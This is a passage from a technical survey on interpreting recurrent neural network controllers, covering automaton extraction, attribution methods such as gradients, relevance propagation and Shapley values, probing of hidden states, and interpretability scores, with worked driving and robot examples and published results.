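L\* also needs a small set of possible input symbols, which most real tasks do not have. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tried L\* on networks that classify film reviews with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words, and L\* ran out of time. The paper's own method turns each review into the sequence of clusters that the hidden state passes through, followed by the label. It arranges these sequences in a tree, counts how many pass through each node, and merges nodes that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for what follows. It then converts the counts into transition probabilities. If the resulting machine does not match the network well enough, the method adds a cluster and starts again.

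Dong and colleagues measure the match by fidelity, the share of test inputs on which the machine $A$ and the network $R$ give the same answer:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{x \in T} \mathbf{1}[A(x) = R(x)]$$

Here $T$ is the test set, and the bracket is 1 if the machine and the network agree and 0 if they disagree. Fidelity does not measure whether the answers are right. On the test strings for one Tomita grammar, an LSTM was only 75% accurate, but the extracted machine agreed with it 99% of the time.

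Machines that kept only the most frequent transitions had fidelities of about 52% to 65%, while the probabilistic machines had fidelities of 82% to over 95%. On the small artificial languages, L\* still had higher fidelity, by 3.4 percentage points on average.

The high figures on reviews need a caveat because the probabilistic machine's input is the sequence of clusters that the network produces as it processes a review, rather than the review itself. The network has therefore already done most of the processing. An engineer could run such a machine alongside a controller to interpret what the controller is doing, but could not use the machine alone to predict how the controller would react to untested traffic.

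Using probabilities in the table would not solve the problem of the faint stop sign either. With the observed proportions, the car would have a one-in-nine chance of starting to brake at each step, and a 35% chance of not having started after nine steps. The network always starts on the ninth step, so the randomness comes entirely from information the clusters leave out.

### Quantising a controller's memory

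A third method changes the network itself so that its memory can take only a limited number of values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, proceed as follows:

1. Run the trained controller and record its hidden states and the features that it extracts from its observations.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for the hidden states and one for the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Here each entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
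3. Insert the autoencoders into the controller, so that the memory and the features pass through these codes at every step.
4. If performance drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run it again, list the codes that occur and enter the observed transitions in a table.
6. Merge equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

For a controller that played the video game *Pong* perfectly, this reduced more than 370 states to three, with 10 observation symbols. Each observation led to the same state regardless of the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the controller did not need memory. The machines for *Bowling* and *Freeway* each had only one observation symbol, so they played a fixed sequence of moves whatever was on the screen.

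In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that minimisation had hidden much of what the controllers were doing, because it merged states from different situations in the game. They went back to the unminimised machines and looked for decision points, the states where the next move depends on the observation. They then removed branches one at a time and kept each change that did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games studied, they could remove every branch, so a fixed sequence of moves scored just as well as the original controllers, which had been reacting to the screen.

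In *Pong*, one controller chose between repeating sequences of moves once per round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and it did not affect the score. A saliency map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for evidence of sensible play.

Both accounts of *Pong*, one in which the controller does not need memory and one in which it does not need observations, can fit the same recordings because these games are deterministic. The same moves always produce the same screens, so a controller that tracks the ball can look identical to one that counts time steps. If a driving simulator replayed identical traffic, it would be just as hard to tell whether a car's controller was responding to the traffic or counting time steps.

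### Control tasks with continuous inputs

Danesh and colleagues also studied three control tasks with continuous sensor readings and some randomness: balancing a pole on a cart (*CartPole*), swinging up a two-part arm (*Acrobot*) and landing a spacecraft (*Lunar Lander*). The table shows results for one of their two code sizes for each task. Higher scores are better.

| Task | States: extracted, pruned, minimised | Score: extracted, pruned, minimised |
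|---|---|---|
| *CartPole* | 7, 4, 3 | 500, 500, 500 |
| *Acrobot* | 12, 4, 3 | −77, −81, −80 |
| *Lunar Lander* | 1,389, 1,321, 19 | 205, 197, 147 |

The pruned *CartPole* machine is easy to follow. It mostly switches between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right, depending on the pole's velocity and, in one of the states, its angle. The *Lunar Lander* machine was hard to simplify and still had 230 decision points after pruning.

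Minimisation lowered the lander's score from 205 to 147, although it should not change behaviour. The paper does not explain the drop, but gaps in the table are a likely cause. The table contains only transitions from recorded runs, and the minimisation algorithm is designed for incomplete tables, so it can fill the gaps in whatever way gives the fewest states. A lander in random conditions will eventually reach one of them.

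In all three tasks, the controller chooses from a few discrete actions. A robot's motor commands, however, vary smoothly, so a Moore machine would need either a great many states or a separate formula in each state to reproduce them. Some memories also have no natural divisions. For example, the loop in the simulated ANYmal's hidden state would become a ring of states, and the number of states would depend only on how finely the engineer divided the loop.

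### Agreement on tests and rare sequences

An extracted machine only approximates the network, like a decision tree fitted to a single neuron, so a safety check on the machine applies to the network only where the two behave the same way. The greatest danger is that they agree on the test sequences but differ on rare sequences that matter for safety.

When Koul and colleagues quantised a controller trained on *Breakout*, it stopped performing a rare but necessary action. After clearing the first board, the player must press the fire button to continue. The original controller did this and scored 773. The quantised versions did not, and the best of them scored 423. This moment was rare in the training data, so the quantised versions reconstructed the hidden state poorly there. The fault was visible in the score, but a fault that appears in one drive out of 10,000 would barely change an average.

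A fidelity test can miss fading memory in the same way. Suppose a stop signal sets a hidden state to 1, the state keeps 95% of its value at each later step, and the car brakes while the value is above 0.2. The car stops braking after 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds at 50 steps a second. In the two-state table, the car brakes until a go signal comes, and a test that ends within 31 steps of the stop signal would not reveal the difference.

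A large test set limits the risk only statistically. If a machine and a network agree on 2,000 independent test sequences, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 0.15%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, disagreements would occur about once a week in a car that encountered 100 such sequences a day, assuming the test sequences are typical of the road. A search for counterexamples, like that of Weiss and colleagues, is a harder test than random sampling. Certainty would require a proof that every hidden state in a group moves to the group given in the table. For anything much larger than the one-unit latch, that requires formal verification of the network itself.

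## Tracing inputs and decoding what is stored

A state diagram describes how a controller would react to many different input sequences, but after an accident, investigators have just one recorded sequence. They want to know which earlier inputs led to the command and what the hidden state contained when the controller issued it. Attribution methods trace the command to earlier inputs by assigning each one a share of the output. To find out what the hidden state contained, analysts train a small decoder, called a probe, to read a physical quantity, such as friction, from it.

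### Gradients through time

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much the output $y$ would change if an earlier input changed slightly. For an input at step $t$ and an output at step $T$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial y(T)}{\partial x(t)} = \frac{\partial y(T)}{\partial h(T)}\; J(T-1)\cdots J(t+1)\;\frac{\partial h(t+1)}{\partial x(t)}$$

with one Jacobian $J$ for each update in between. If the Jacobians shrink small changes, the gradient fades with every step. For a leaky unit this is the right answer, because the influence of the input fades at the same rate.

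The gradient is badly misleading for the latch that controls the car's brakes. A stop signal of 2 moves the latch from Drive to Brake, and the car keeps braking afterwards. Without the signal, it would not have braked at all. Yet ten steps later, the derivative of the state with respect to the signal is only about 0.0002, because a slightly weaker signal would have had the same effect.

In an LSTM, the forget gates largely determine how fast the gradient fades. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) derives an approximation that also includes the output gate and the slope of the $\tanh$ at every step. Along the cell state, those two factors apply only once, at the end, so the product of the forget gates is a better approximation. If every forget gate is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the gradient remains after 100 steps.

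They tested this on sequences of random noise, 100 steps long with 100 features, in which a known block of values revealed the correct class. With the block in the middle 40 steps, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the sequences correctly, so it must have used the block, but the overlap between its saliency map and the input was 0.000. The paper's leading illustration puts the block in the first 30 steps, where the LSTM was right only 53.4% of the time. That network had learned almost nothing, so its blank map is poor evidence that saliency maps fail.

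Their remedy feeds the LSTM a weighted mixture of all inputs so far at each step, so the gradient can reach early inputs directly. The overlap rose to between 0.10 and 0.12, though even a perfect map would score below 1 because the comparison includes the noise. But the remedy changes the network, and a controller that runs for hours could hardly store every past input.

### Relevance propagation through gates

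Layer-wise relevance propagation does not rely on slopes. It starts with the value of the output and passes it backwards, and each unit divides what it receives among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. For a weighted sum $z_s = \sum_j a_j w_{js}$, the rule is

$$R_j = \sum_s \frac{a_j w_{js}}{z_s}\,R_s$$

where $R$ is the relevance. A small term in the denominator usually prevents division by zero. Apart from what this term and the constants absorb, the relevance of all the inputs adds up to the output.

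An LSTM also multiplies signals by gates, and it is not obvious how to divide the relevance of the product between them. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues defend a rule that gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate (*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, 2019). They argue that a gate controls the flow of information without being information. They also compare the product with the nearest point where it is zero. There the signal is zero and the gate is unchanged, so the signal accounts for the whole difference. The calculation is exact if the signal does not pass through a $\tanh$.

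Under this rule, and with some simplifications, the relevance of content that entered the cell $k$ steps ago is proportional to that content times the product of the $k$ forget-gate values since then, so only the forget gates reduce it over time.

However, the rule can hide the cause of a failure from accident investigators. Suppose a reflection pushes the forget gate to zero and erases the memory of the pedestrian, so the car fails to brake. The reflection caused the failure, but it receives no relevance if it acted only through the gate. Arras and colleagues also propose LSTMs that are easier to explain. One has its forget gate fixed at 1, so it could never erase the memory of the pedestrian, and has no direct connection from the input to the other gates.

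### Shapley values for three frames

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who produced it together. Here the players are time steps. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the steps in the set $S$ keep their real inputs and the others receive neutral ones. With $n$ steps, the share of step $p$ is

$$\phi_p = \sum_{S \not\ni p} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{p\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

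This is the average change when step $p$ joins the others, taken over every order in which they could join.

Suppose the hidden state of a car's recurrent network starts at 0. At each frame, it keeps half its value and adds the strength of the evidence for a pedestrian. The brake command equals the final state, capped at 1. If the evidence over three frames is 1.6, 0.4 and 0.6, the final state is $0.25 \times 1.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2$, so the command is 1. If only one of the frames contained its evidence, the command would be 0.4 for the first, 0.2 for the second or 0.6 for the third.

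The first frame adds 0.4 when it joins no other frame or just one. When it joins both of the others, it adds only 0.2, because they already produce 0.8. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so its share is

$$\phi_1 = \frac{0.4}{3} + \frac{0.4}{6} + \frac{0.4}{6} + \frac{0.2}{3} = 0.33$$

The methods disagree even in this tiny network:

| Method | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
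| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion (remove one frame) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1 |

The gradient is zero throughout because braking is already at its maximum. Occlusion assigns zero to the second frame because the other two frames are enough for full braking. The last two methods both account for the whole command but split it differently because they define a frame's share differently, and neither split is the true one.

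### Applying Shapley values to long sequences

Standard software for Shapley values changes only the current input, so it misses the effect of earlier inputs carried in the hidden state. In *TimeSHAP*, Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) change inputs throughout the sequence. They considered treating the hidden state as one extra feature, but this would give the whole past a single score.

The number of combinations doubles with every step, so one second at 50 steps a second gives about $10^{15}$. Bento and colleagues therefore sample combinations and group old inputs. They move a split point back from the latest step, calculate one Shapley value for the inputs before it and another for those after it, and treat the earlier inputs as a single input once their value falls below a threshold. This grouping could hide a stop signal and a later go signal if both are among the earlier inputs and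 their effects cancel out.

One study traced the scores of a GRU that detects bank account takeovers back to its inputs. In the cases the network flagged, the latest event accounted for only 41% of the score on average. The client's age accounted for a surprisingly large share, and a later audit confirmed that older clients had a higher false-alarm rate. The audit is useful outside evidence for the explanation, which had pointed to the fault first.

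Bento and colleagues replace removed inputs with average values, but an average camera frame doesn't resemble any real street. *GRAIL* (2026) uses a generative model to fill the gaps with realistic values, which makes the explanation depend on a second model. Other recent methods reduce the number of units to score. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) groups related features and stretches of time, and *ShapeX* (2025) scores segments that match learned shapes, with computation per segment that grows in proportion to the number of segments. If a test needs scores for single time points, *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends dividing a segment's score evenly among its points, which preserves the total.

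The shares explain the command for a fixed set of frames. None of these calculations accounts for how different driving would change later frames. If the first frame had really been empty, the car would have braked less and the third frame would have looked different.

### Benchmarks with known answers

An explanation can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers test attribution methods on tasks where they know which inputs matter. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers at random positions in a sequence. On addition, gradient times input, occlusion and relevance propagation with the signal-take-all rule all worked almost perfectly. Their results differed on subtraction, which requires the network to remember which number came first. The table shows averages over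 50 networks. An ideal method would score 1, −1 and 100%.

| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.979 | −0.988 | 98.3% |
| Occlusion | 0.990 | −0.690 | 25.4% |
| Relevance propagation, all to signal | 0.985 | −0.993 | 99.3% |
| Relevance propagation, split with gate | 0.031 | −0.084 | 15.0% |
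| Contextual decomposition | −0.259 | −0.500 | 49.4% |

Contextual decomposition splits the LSTM's calculation into a part due to a chosen stretch of input and a remainder. Arras and colleagues think occlusion failed because the networks were trained only on sequences with two numbers and didn't work properly when one was missing. Shapley values could have the same problem, since computing them also involves removing inputs.

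Two versions of relevance propagation that differ only in how they treat gates score 99.3% and 15.0% in the last column, so readers learn very little from a safety report that mentions "relevance propagation" without naming the rule. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also assigns no relevance to the gates. Gradient times input did well on subtraction but worse on film reviews. When Arras and colleagues deleted the words it ranked highest, accuracy fell 66% as much as it did with the best occlusion method. With the signal-take-all rule, accuracy fell 97% as much.

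Ismail, Gunady and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They built 70 synthetic datasets with 50 features and 50 time steps and compared ten saliency methods on LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers. They report results only for networks with over 95% accuracy, which avoids the problem in their earlier paper, where the LSTM looked untrained. To check a saliency map, they replaced the inputs it ranked highest with fresh noise of the kind used to build the data, so the changed sequences still resembled the training data.

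For LSTMs, removing the inputs that the methods ranked highest did not clearly reduce accuracy more than removing inputs at random. Across the networks, the methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every feature at those steps as important. In a car, they might identify the right moment but fail to show whether the camera or the radar mattered.

Ismail and colleagues improved the maps by scoring time and features separately. They blank out each time step and measure how much the whole map changes, then do the same for individual features at the highest-scoring steps. They then multiply the two scores. For a convolutional network on the datasets with a moving block, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 0.225 to 0.335, still far from a perfect score of 1. The method also needs far more computation.

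*TempShap* (2026) still cites the 2020 result as a reason not to trust saliency maps across time steps. It assigns a Shapley value to each feature at each time step in a forecasting model, based on how much that input reduces the error. Researchers now have many more ways to divide credit among inputs, but the tests by Arras and Ismail do not include any network that runs in closed loop.

### Probes and their controls

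Attribution starts with the inputs. A probe starts with the hidden state and asks whether a chosen quantity $q$ is present in it. The analyst freezes the controller, records its hidden states in a simulator where $q$ is known, and fits a decoder, often a linear one:

$$\hat q = w \cdot h + b$$

The decoder must then predict $q$ in whole runs held out from training. Successive hidden states are nearly identical, so randomly splitting individual time steps would put near-copies in both the training and test sets.

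Accurate decoding of $q$ alone is weak evidence that the controller learned to store it. Suppose a drone's payload varies between flights, and each sensor reading equals the payload plus random noise with the same variance as the payload. A decoder that sees one reading can explain 50% of the variation in payload. A leaky unit with $a = 0.9$ averages the noise over time, so a decoder that sees only the unit's state can explain 95%, even though the unit is untrained.

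An analyst should therefore fit the same decoder to several alternatives:

- the current observation, to find out how much needs no memory
- the hidden state of an untrained network of the same design, to find out how much any recurrent network would carry
- the trained network's states with the values of $q$ shuffled between runs, to find out how much the decoder can memorise

Only an advantage over all of these suggests that training made the controller keep the quantity. A simple decoder also makes the result easier to interpret, because a large one could compute $q$ from fragments of other information.

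In 2018 OpenAI described an LSTM that controlled a robot hand as it turned a block. After five seconds of simulated handling, researchers could correctly predict from the LSTM's hidden state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with about 50% by guessing. They could also decode properties of a simulated Rubik's Cube and its surroundings from the hidden state of the network that controlled OpenAI's 2019 cube-handling hand.

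In 2022, Takahiro Miki and colleagues published a walking controller for the four-legged robot ANYmal that uses a recurrent network to combine leg sensing with a terrain map. They trained a decoder together with the controller to reconstruct the true terrain heights and other quantities that the robot does not measure directly, such as friction. An engineer can use the decoded terrain to see when contact with the ground has corrected a faulty map. But because the decoder helped shape the hidden state during training, its success is not evidence that a controller would store terrain without that training. The *RAPTOR* drone controller, by contrast, stored the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio without being trained to do so.

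### Finding the units that carry information

A probe can show that a quantity is somewhere in the hidden state without showing which units the network needs for it. In *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations*, Hintze, Najam and Schossau (2025) look for "information relays", units that carry information shared by the input and the output and not available in the remaining units. They start with all the units and repeatedly drop the one that contributes least. For 12 units, this takes 77 comparisons, compared with 4,096 for testing every subset.

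Researchers trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs on two small tasks, one of which was to watch a moving block and later report its size, direction and brightness. They trained 20 networks for each combination of task, network type and delay before the answer. Setting the relay units for one property to zero damaged answers about that property more than about the others. Each property was typically spread over several units, and a unit often carried more than one property.

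In GRUs and LSTMs, the information stayed in the same units after about three steps. In plain networks trained with a fixed delay, it kept moving from unit to unit, so a probe fitted one step after an event could fail three steps later even though the network still held the information. Plain networks trained with varying delays behaved more like the GRUs and LSTMs, so the stability of the storage depends on the training schedule as well as the design. All the networks had only 12 units, and it is not yet known whether the same holds in a controller with hundreds.

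### Pictures of the hidden state and a driving example

Visual tools help when an engineer does not yet know what to look for. LSTMVis searches for inputs that produce similar patterns in the hidden state, and RNNVis groups related units and words. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* places every recorded state on a two-dimensional map and colours it by the answer the network would give if the sequence ended there. The path of states for one film review starts in the positive region and crosses into the negative one as the network processes more of the text.

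The tool maps states with t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so the tool also plots the true distances between states. Its examples are all text classifiers. With a controller, an engineer could colour each state by the motor command and look for places where similar states lead to very different commands.

In *On the Road to Clarity*, Roshdi, Petzold and colleagues (2024) examined a 512-cell LSTM that predicts what a pedestrian in simulated traffic will see next. A driver-assistance system could use these predictions as a warning, but the network does not steer a car. The researchers searched for cells that became active during a chosen event or followed the pedestrian's movements, and judged 82 to be interpretable. One was active while the pedestrian stopped and looked towards the street, and another followed the angle of the head.

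However, the network receives the pedestrian's movement and head angle as inputs at every step, so a cell that follows them may just be passing them on. The first control for probes is meant to detect this. With 512 cells and one scene of 400 frames, some cells would also match a chosen interval by chance. Roshdi and colleagues did not silence any of the cells to test whether the predictions depended on them.

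They also used relevance propagation to highlight parts of the image and found a correlation of 0.46 between the resulting maps and maps of human attention. The attention maps came from another neural network trained to imitate drivers, although the LSTM predicts a pedestrian's view. Even perfect agreement with real people would show only that the relevance map looks plausible.

The study's most worrying finding was that raising ten of the 50 numbers that encode the image made the LSTM predict a cyclist where the input showed a car. The relevance map highlighted the right region, but only the altered input revealed the error.

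### Testing whether the controller uses what it stores

A controller can store a quantity that has no effect on its actions. For example, a walking robot's controller might have two hidden units. The first sets stride length, and the second stores ground friction but has no connection to the motors or to the first unit. A probe would decode friction perfectly, but the robot would still walk onto ice at full speed.

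To test for use, an engineer can change the hidden state so that the decoder reads a different value $q'$, and then observe the action. For a linear decoder, the smallest such change is

$$h' = h + (q' - \hat q)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

If the controller uses the friction estimate in its hidden state, changing that state to lower the decoded value should shorten the stride. A change of the same size in a random direction serves as a baseline, because any large enough disturbance may alter the gait.

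A negative result can mislead if the network stores friction twice. The decoder may read one copy while the motors depend on the other, so editing the first changes nothing. Rush and colleagues silenced groups of units in the walking robot, and Li and colleagues transplanted a whole hidden state in the mazes. Neither method relies on the decoder's direction, but such broad interventions show less precisely what information the network uses. When OpenAI erased the hidden state of its cube-handling hand during a run, the hand slowed and then recovered. This shows that the network used its memory, but not that it used the cube's size.

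The engineer should also test the robot's stride in closed loop. In a simulator, the engineer could place the robot on ice, set the decoded friction to that of dry concrete and let it walk. If it lengthens its stride and slips, the stored value affects its safety. If the value returns to that of ice within a few steps as the feet start to slide, the engineer also learns how quickly the controller corrects a wrong friction estimate.

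## Scoring how interpretable a controller is

A manufacturer choosing between two controllers for the same robot may want to know which one its engineers will understand better. Researchers have proposed many scores for this, but they measure different things. An explanation can match the network's computation and still be too long to read. A short, clear explanation can misdescribe what the network does, or change completely when a sensor reading changes slightly. Even an explanation with none of these faults may not help anyone predict or correct what the robot does.

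### Faithfulness and stability

The usual test of faithfulness is deletion. The analyst removes inputs in the order an explanation ranks them and plots the output against the share removed. The score is the area under this curve. A smaller area is better because removing the most important inputs first should make the output fall quickly.

For the car that brakes on the evidence in three frames, Shapley values rank the third frame highest, then the first, then the second. Removing the frames in that order lowers the brake command from 1 to 0.6, then 0.2, then 0, which gives an area of 0.43. A random order gives 0.57 on average, and the worst order gives 0.70.

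*D'BEAST* (2026) applies the same idea to the past experiences of a simulated driving agent. It explains a decision made shortly before a failure by finding the logged bad experiences that led to that decision. For all 47 decisions studied, removing those experiences changed the agent's choice, while removing the same number of other, randomly chosen bad experiences never did. The agent stores what it learns in a table, where each experience affects only a few entries. In a neural network, one experience can affect every weight, so the test would be harder to run and interpret.

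A saliency map can also look convincing because it traces the outlines in an image, whatever the network computes. To check for this, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and comparing the new map with the original. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scores the comparison with a rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and near 0 if they are unrelated. A high correlation means the map hardly depends on what the network learned.

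Only two of the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed the check, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). Layer-wise relevance propagation, which did well on small LSTMs, did badly in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), where the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised. The check also has a weakness, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its result depends on the images and the task. These studies used image classifiers. For a recurrent controller, an engineer would also need to randomise the recurrent weights. If a map of past frames barely changes when those weights are randomised, the map does not show what the memory holds.

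Stability can be scored by how much an explanation $E$ changes when the input $x$ changes slightly to $x'$:

$$\max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

In the braking example, the first two frames contribute 0.6, so the command reaches its maximum when the evidence in the third frame is 0.4. At 0.399 the gradients for the three frames are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and at 0.401 they are all zero. The ratio of the change in the gradients to the change in the input is about 570, so the explanation scores as very unstable. But the gradients are exact on both sides, and the jump comes from the controller. Smoothing the explanation to improve this score would hide the point at which the brakes stop responding to further evidence.

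### Simplicity and usefulness

Simplicity scores count the parts of a controller or of its explanation. *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) reports the number of rules and the average number of conditions someone must check to follow one decision. For the video game *Seaquest*, an earlier controller had 16 rules and needed about 24 checks per decision, while the paper's controller has two to four rules and needs about three. But its rules only choose between skills, such as moving to a target. Neural networks carry out those skills, and the scores don't count them. Scored this way, a car controller with the single rule "if there is an obstacle, avoid it" would do very well, even though the rule doesn't explain how the car avoids the obstacle.

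*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) measures a controller's interpretability by writing it as a plain Python program, with every operation explicit, and recording the program's size and the time it takes to compute one action. The study covered about 40,000 linear formulas, decision trees and small feedforward networks. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when judged by computing time, but networks could be more interpretable than trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by program size. This is because a tree uses only one of its branches for each action, but its program has to include all of them.

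Neither measure accounts for memory. The one-unit latch is a single line of code and takes almost no time to run, but a person predicting whether it will brake may need to know about a stop signal from ten minutes ago.

Usefulness is usually scored by simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the system's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines an explanation's contribution as a difference:

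$$\text{benefit} = \text{accuracy with the explanation} - \text{accuracy without it}$$

*ConSim* (2025) uses a language model instead of a person as the predictor, which makes large tests easier to run. The predictor sees example outputs from the model being explained, then predicts that model's outputs for new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can reach the right answer without using the explanation, in which case the score no longer measures the explanation.

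### Fitting a tree to each neuron

The most detailed attempt to score robot controllers comes from Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, which appeared at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2023. They start from the idea that a controller is easier to understand if each neuron deals with one behaviour. Nobody has a list of a robot's behaviours in advance, so they build one from the network:

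1. Run the trained controller and record the state of the world and every neuron's response.
2. For each neuron, fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the world state.
3. Treat each path through a tree as one behaviour. In a pendulum task, one neuron's tree had a single split, at an angular velocity of 0.33, and so gave two behaviours.
4. Train a second tree that works backwards from the neuron's response to the path, for use when the true world state is unknown.

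The first of three scores, response variance, measures how much a neuron's response still varies within one path, and lower is better. Responses are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the variance is averaged over paths and neurons.

The other two use mutual information. $I[z;P]$ is the number of bits that a neuron's response $z$ reveals about whether path $P$ applies, and the entropy $H[P]$ is the number of bits needed to settle the matter. The mutual information gap compares the best neuron for each path, $i^*$, with its closest rival:

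$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{H[P_k]} \Bigl( I[z^{i^*};P_k] - \max_{j \neq i^*} I_c[z^j;P_k] \Bigr)$$

Modularity compares each neuron's best path, $k^*$, with all the others, and averages the result over the neurons:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_{k \neq k^*} I_c[z^i;P_k]^2}{(K-1)\, I[z^i;P_{k^*}]^2}$$

$K$ is the number of paths, and higher is better for both scores. $I_c$ corrects $I$ for overlap between paths, such as "fast" and "very fast", which should not count against a neuron. Wang and colleagues subtract the information that a path shares with the neuron's best path and replace any negative result with zero. This gives a lower bound on the quantity they want, so the published gaps and modularities may be somewhat too high.

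### Two neurons in a lane-keeping car

Suppose a car is equally likely to be left or right of the lane centre and, independently, equally likely to point left or right. Neuron 1 has the value 1 when the car is right of the centre and 0 otherwise. Each tree may split only once. The table shows the scores for three versions of neuron 2.

| Neuron 2 | Variance | Information gap | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|
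| 1 if the car points right, else 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 if it points left; if it points right, 0.5 on the left of the lane and 1 on the right | 0.016 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Exact copy of neuron 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, neuron 2 reveals the heading completely (1 bit) and the position half the time (0.5 bits). The gap between the neurons is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the two position paths and 1 for the two heading paths, so the average is 0.75.

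The last row shows a flaw in the correction. Two neurons that do the same job should have a gap of zero, and without the correction they would. But the copy's best path is the one being scored, so the correction subtracts all of its information. If the team's software follows the printed formula, a controller that duplicates a neuron and ignores the heading can still get perfect scores. Duplicates matter because they can hide the effect of editing a stored value.

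### Results in three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared a feedforward network, a GRU, an LSTM and three continuous-time recurrent networks: the neural circuit policy (NCP), the CfC and the ODE-RNN. The NCP, which study co-author Hasani helped to design, is a small, sparsely wired controller made of liquid units. The CfC is a faster approximation of a liquid network, and the ODE-RNN follows a learned differential equation. The team analysed only four neurons per network for the pendulum, ten for HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner) and eight for driving. The figures below are averages over five training runs.

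| Network | Pendulum: variance | Pendulum: gap | HalfCheetah: variance | HalfCheetah: gap | HalfCheetah: paths per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.024 | 0.301 | 0.019 | 0.182 | 5.66 |
| GRU | 0.033 | 0.276 | 0.026 | 0.183 | 5.78 |
| LSTM | 0.022 | 0.230 | 0.011 | 0.145 | 5.62 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.029 | 0.306 | 0.021 | 0.188 | 6.00 |
| CfC | 0.027 | 0.289 | 0.023 | 0.160 | 5.94 |
| NCP | 0.024 | 0.365 | 0.011 | 0.216 | 3.94 |

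The NCP has the largest gap in both tasks. The LSTM has the smallest, although its variance is among the lowest. Its neurons therefore respond steadily within a path, but each is hard to match to a single path. Modularity differs little between the networks, ranging only from 0.960 to 0.979 in HalfCheetah.

In the driving task, the networks use camera images to steer a simulated car along its lane. "New concepts" is the number of symbols that a neuron's rules introduce.

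| Network | Variance | Gap | Modularity | Paths per neuron | New concepts | Distance without a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.012 | 0.135 | 0.970 | 4.88 | 2.88 | 100% |
| GRU | 0.016 | 0.161 | 0.980 | 3.88 | 1.75 | 92% |
| LSTM | 0.017 | 0.195 | 0.985 | 4.25 | 2.38 | 100% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.015 | 0.159 | 0.977 | 5.25 | 2.75 | 42% |
| CfC | 0.019 | 0.139 | 0.968 | 5.50 | 3.00 | 99% |
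| NCP | 0.007 | 0.390 | 0.977 | 4.12 | 1.88 | 100% |

The NCP's gap is twice the LSTM's, but the GRU has fewer paths per neuron and fewer new concepts, and the LSTM has the highest modularity, so which network counts as most interpretable depends on the score. The paper gives no spread for the driving results, so they may come from one trained network of each type. None of these scores measures safe driving. The ODE-RNN crashed on most of the track, but its gap is close to the GRU's.

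Wang and colleagues argue that the gap is the best of their three scores because it agrees best with simplicity. They measured this agreement by the gap's rank correlation with the number of paths per neuron, signed so that positive values mean agreement. It was 0.43 for the pendulum, 0.42 for HalfCheetah and 0.66 for driving. The driving figure comes from six networks, and a rank correlation across six has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. In HalfCheetah, the averages for the six network types give a correlation of only 0.03, so the reported 0.42 presumably comes from individual training runs.

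The comparison is also partly circular, because the gap and the number of paths come from the same trees. When the team required each path in the pendulum trees to cover at least 20% of the data instead of 10%, the feedforward network overtook the NCP, with a gap of 0.380 to the NCP's 0.343.

### What the trees cannot see

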